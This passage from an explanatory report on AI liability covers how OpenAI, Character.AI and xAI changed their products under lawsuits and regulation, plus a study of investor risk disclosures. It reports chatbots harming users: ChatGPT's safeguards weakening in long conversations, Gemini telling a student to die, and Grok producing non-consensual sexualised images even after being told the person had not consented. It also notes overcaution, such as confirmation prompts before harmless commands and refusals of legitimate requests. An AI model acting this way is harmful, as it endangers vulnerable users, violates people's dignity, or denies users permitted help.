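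Under Shavell's theory, one remedy would be to charge users for the risk. A user who values the answer at $2 would pay 21 cents for it. Chatbot companies seldom price individual questions this way, and doing so would be hard on people who rely on free accounts. The law makes the problem worse because a user harmed by a bad answer may have a claim, while a user harmed by a refusal usually has none. A developer facing heavy liability therefore has a reason to count only the harm from bad answers.

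Developers might also withdraw from risky markets such as schools, and some withdrawal is desirable. With retraining and the filter, each pupil's use of the homework tutor costs $12.10 to provide and causes another 75 cents of expected losses, or $12.85 in total. A family that values the tutor at $12.50 should not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer does not pay for the remaining losses, so the price is $12.10 and the family buys the tutor. Strict liability raises the price to $12.85, so the family does not buy it.

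Withdrawal goes too far when developers expect to pay more than the harm they cause. If courts awarded twice the real losses, the price would rise to $13.60, and families who valued the tutor at $13 would lose a product worth having. The same could happen if the tutor also benefited people the developer cannot charge, such as classmates who learn from a pupil it has helped.

No liability rule can fully solve this problem. Shavell explains that the developer and the user would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of a risky activity, but any damages the developer pays reduce the user's loss. The developer could instead pay the state a fine equal to the harm, while users bear their own losses. In theory, that would give both the right incentives, but a pupil whose laptop was broken would get no compensation.

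Users might also become careless. Shavell notes that if water heater manufacturers had to pay for every leak, owners might stop draining their heaters or checking for early signs of trouble. Manufacturers might then add safety features that cost much more than the owners' care would have. Similarly, an AI developer might make its model require confirmation before every harmless command because a few pupils paste commands without reading them.

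This carelessness would not matter for most of the pupils in the homework example, because the effort of checking outweighs the harm it prevents. But the pupil with her parents' accounts on her laptop should check, and she would have no financial reason to if the developer always paid. A contributory negligence rule would restore that reason. When the danger is physical, she already has enough reason to check, since no payment would fully make up for breathing chlorine gas.

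Product liability does not necessarily slow innovation, according to a 1993 model by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore that Laufer and colleagues cite. A company that expects to pay for accidents may put more research into safer designs.

Liability can also discourage safety work if doing that work makes a company liable. In the 1990s, the online service Prodigy hired people to moderate its users' posts, while its competitor CompuServe did not moderate. Courts held Prodigy responsible for defamatory posts because it moderated, but did not hold CompuServe responsible. Congress passed Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for users' posts, partly because it worried that such rulings would lead companies to stop moderating. An AI developer could face a similar choice if searching for faults gave claimants evidence against it and not knowing about faults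 protected it. It would have more reason to search if the law also held it responsible for faults that a reasonable search would have found.

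## What developers have done under legal pressure

OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI have changed their products since families and regulators began taking action against them. A company facing such action can retrain its model, add filters and monitoring, limit who may use the model, or rewrite its terms of service.

Retraining a model can also improve other companies' products built on it, such as the homework tutor, which an alert for parents in the developer's own chatbot cannot do. New terms of service may change who pays for harm without making the model's answers any safer.

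A change that a developer makes after a lawsuit may have other causes. Developers release new models every few months anyway, and lawsuits tend to coincide with bad publicity, questions from regulators and new laws. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the lawsuit.

### OpenAI retrains its default model

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned the subject, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI said it was working on this and would soon introduce parental controls. Over the following year it announced these changes:

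| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Plan to send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model | Monitoring |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts to parents | Access limits and monitoring |
| 3 October 2025 | Retrained default model | Retraining |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | Access limits |
| 14 May 2026 | Further training, and notes about earlier warning signs | Retraining and monitoring |
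| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Access limits and filters |

OpenAI has published the most evidence about the October retraining. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad replies, checked the descriptions with outside experts, trained the model to follow them and measured the results in three ways.

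| Subject of conversation | Good replies on a hard test, before and after | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |

The first column comes from automated grading against OpenAI's own definitions, on conversations the company chose because models tend to fail them. The clinicians found smaller improvements, although they compared the new model with an older baseline. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The estimates for real use are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean bad replies dropped from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%.

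These figures are good evidence that OpenAI changed the model itself, but weaker evidence that harm fell, because they are counts of replies rather than injuries.

OpenAI also estimated in October that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported that more training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score above 95% cannot rise by half, so the two tests presumably differed, and a high score on one may not predict a high score on the other. The May update also introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier conversations that the model can use when it detects a serious risk. In OpenAI's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which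 suggests that this safeguard did little to reduce quality.

Some of this work began before the Raines sued. In an earlier post, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had introduced reminders to take breaks. GPT-5, released earlier in August, reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI work faster or publish more, but it cannot have caused the earlier improvements. Fear of being sued might explain them, since Sewell Setzer's mother had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI.

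### Alerts and age checks

Parental controls let a parent link her account to her child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI warns in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that the safeguards are "not foolproof" and that some alerts will be false alarms. The company consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were also reviewing its plans to restructure, so it had a reason to satisfy them that was unrelated to the Raines.

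False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly per million users, about seven false alarms for every real one. A stricter threshold would spare many families a frightening message, but it would miss more children in danger.

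Age prediction has a commercial explanation as well as a legal one. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced the plan three weeks after the Raines sued, and OpenAI released the system the following January. The system estimates a user's age from signals such as when they are active and how long they have had the account. When the estimate is uncertain, it applies the teenage settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI also planned to give adults access to some previously restricted content, and had to distinguish adults from children first.

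An adult whom ChatGPT's age prediction system mistakes for a minor loses access to some content until she proves her age, usually by sending a selfie to a company called Persona. In Italy, Persona may also ask for an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfies and documents within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. That reduces the privacy risk, but an adult who does not want to send Persona a selfie still has to accept restrictions meant for teenagers.

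### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, while facing lawsuits from many families and the state of Florida. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it promised stronger protections by default, alerts about eating disorders, and reminders to discourage pupils from copying homework answers. The safety organisation Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in total.

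Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the launch as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a new model. Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, for example, and its replies became about half as long, which may make them easier for a distressed teenager to read. But it missed more than one in four crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged in advance to be necessary.

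The alerts performed poorly. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of these failures, but other accounts in the test had been linked for longer. On accounts that testers used for weeks, two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, which could be an improvement, but four alerts are too few to tell.

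Age prediction also failed in this test. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage settings, even when testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The Family Online Safety Institute had also found weaknesses in age checks in an earlier evaluation, which TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates to November 2025.

With the tutoring mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch. A school that relied on the announcement might have expected ChatGPT to complete fewer.

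Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to them for now. A year earlier, one of its directors had called the parental controls a good starting point. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause the differences in results. The testing can still show that several advertised protections often failed after the launch.

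### Character.AI removes chat for minors

Character.AI introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, the same day Setzer's family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can hardly design such changes in a day, so Character.AI had probably started earlier, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit.

A year later, Character.AI went much further. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system for checking ages. Until the ban took effect, minors could chat for no more than two hours a day. Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

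This access limit protects teenagers without requiring the company to make its model safer for them. It also took the main feature away from about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some of those two million people had presumably used it harmlessly, for instance to write stories or practise a language.

The company said that news reports and questions from regulators had influenced its decision. California had also passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month, and two US senators proposed banning them for minors the day before the announcement. With so many possible causes within a few weeks, the timing cannot show how much the lawsuits mattered.

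Ending these chats must reduce exposure for every teenager the system correctly identifies. The overall effect depends on how many teenagers register as adults or move to another chatbot, and no published data seem to establish either number. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts about the age checks, although child safety advocates praised the decision.

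### Grok and the EU ban on "nudification" apps

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, first put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treated Grok like a host for other people's pictures, although xAI's model had produced them.

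The first restriction, on 9 January, limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. This made abuse easier to trace, but anyone who paid could still misuse the tools. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X described this as a technological measure and did not say that xAI had retrained the model.

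Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). The second restriction came two days after Ofcom's announcement, so regulatory pressure is a plausible cause. But public outrage and the temporary blocks that Indonesia and Malaysia had already placed on Grok may also have contributed.

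Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Far fewer sexualised images were appearing in public by then, but the chatbot still produced them in most of the reporters' attempts, even after they said the person had not consented. X's filter seems to have reduced the most visible abuse without removing the model's ability to produce such images. The filter also hinders legitimate users, such as a swimwear shop that wants to edit pictures of a consenting model.

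Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk duties. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. The ban should be simple to apply to an app that only undresses people in photographs, but it is harder to apply to a general image editor, whose developer has to prevent one use while keeping thousands of others. The ban has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to know whether it has reduced the number of victims.

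### Terms and their enforcement

A developer facing lawsuits has more reason to improve its products than to give up protective terms, which it may need in court. When Pandit and colleagues examined ChatGPT's terms in November 2025, a month after the retraining, OpenAI still made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within its rules. A single examination cannot show whether the lawsuits had changed anything. They also cite a study that found 11 AI companies' privacy policies grew longer and vaguer over time, though privacy policies are different from liability clauses.

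A usage policy protects people only if someone enforces it. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced theirs. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI explained that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, they may tell the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Three weeks later, it said it might contact them about a teenager in acute distress if it could not reach a parent.

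Outsiders cannot judge how well the procedure works from its description alone. The post did not include how many conversations the team reviews or how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and successful appeals, which give some idea of scale but not of how many dangerous users the company missed.

A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed why the threshold for calling the police matters. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June but did not alert the police because it did not consider the threat imminent. Seven families sued in April. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman apologised and that OpenAI said it had already strengthened its guardrails.

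Klyman observed in 2024 that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. He also warned that stricter enforcement could lead to closer surveillance of users and more refusals of legitimate requests.

### Which harms companies report to investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are therefore a rough guide to which AI harms the companies expect to cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, identified who had provided or deployed each system, and compared the incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. In 1,901 cases, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

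Researchers sorted AI incidents and companies' warnings to investors into the same 24 types of risk. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or afterwards.

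Half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. This fits the pattern well, but the data cover only disclosures, not what the incidents cost the companies.

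Companies had warned of the risk in advance in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss problems specific to AI.

Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning with details of what had happened. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after the company had a similar incident of its own. Most of the 972 came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies added warnings at about the same time. This suggests a general change in how companies wrote about AI more than lessons learned from particular failures.

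The study provides little evidence on how responsibility is divided between a developer and an integrator. Its main analysis leaves out upstream suppliers, such as the developer whose model runs inside a homework tutor. Including them added 53 incidents, and the undisclosed share stayed at about half. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. AI models did most of the coding, and their coding closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents. The databases depend on press coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist reported.

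A warning to investors may lead managers to monitor a risk, but it does not make the product safer. The safety measures that Allmendinger and colleagues describe followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled and repaired the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.
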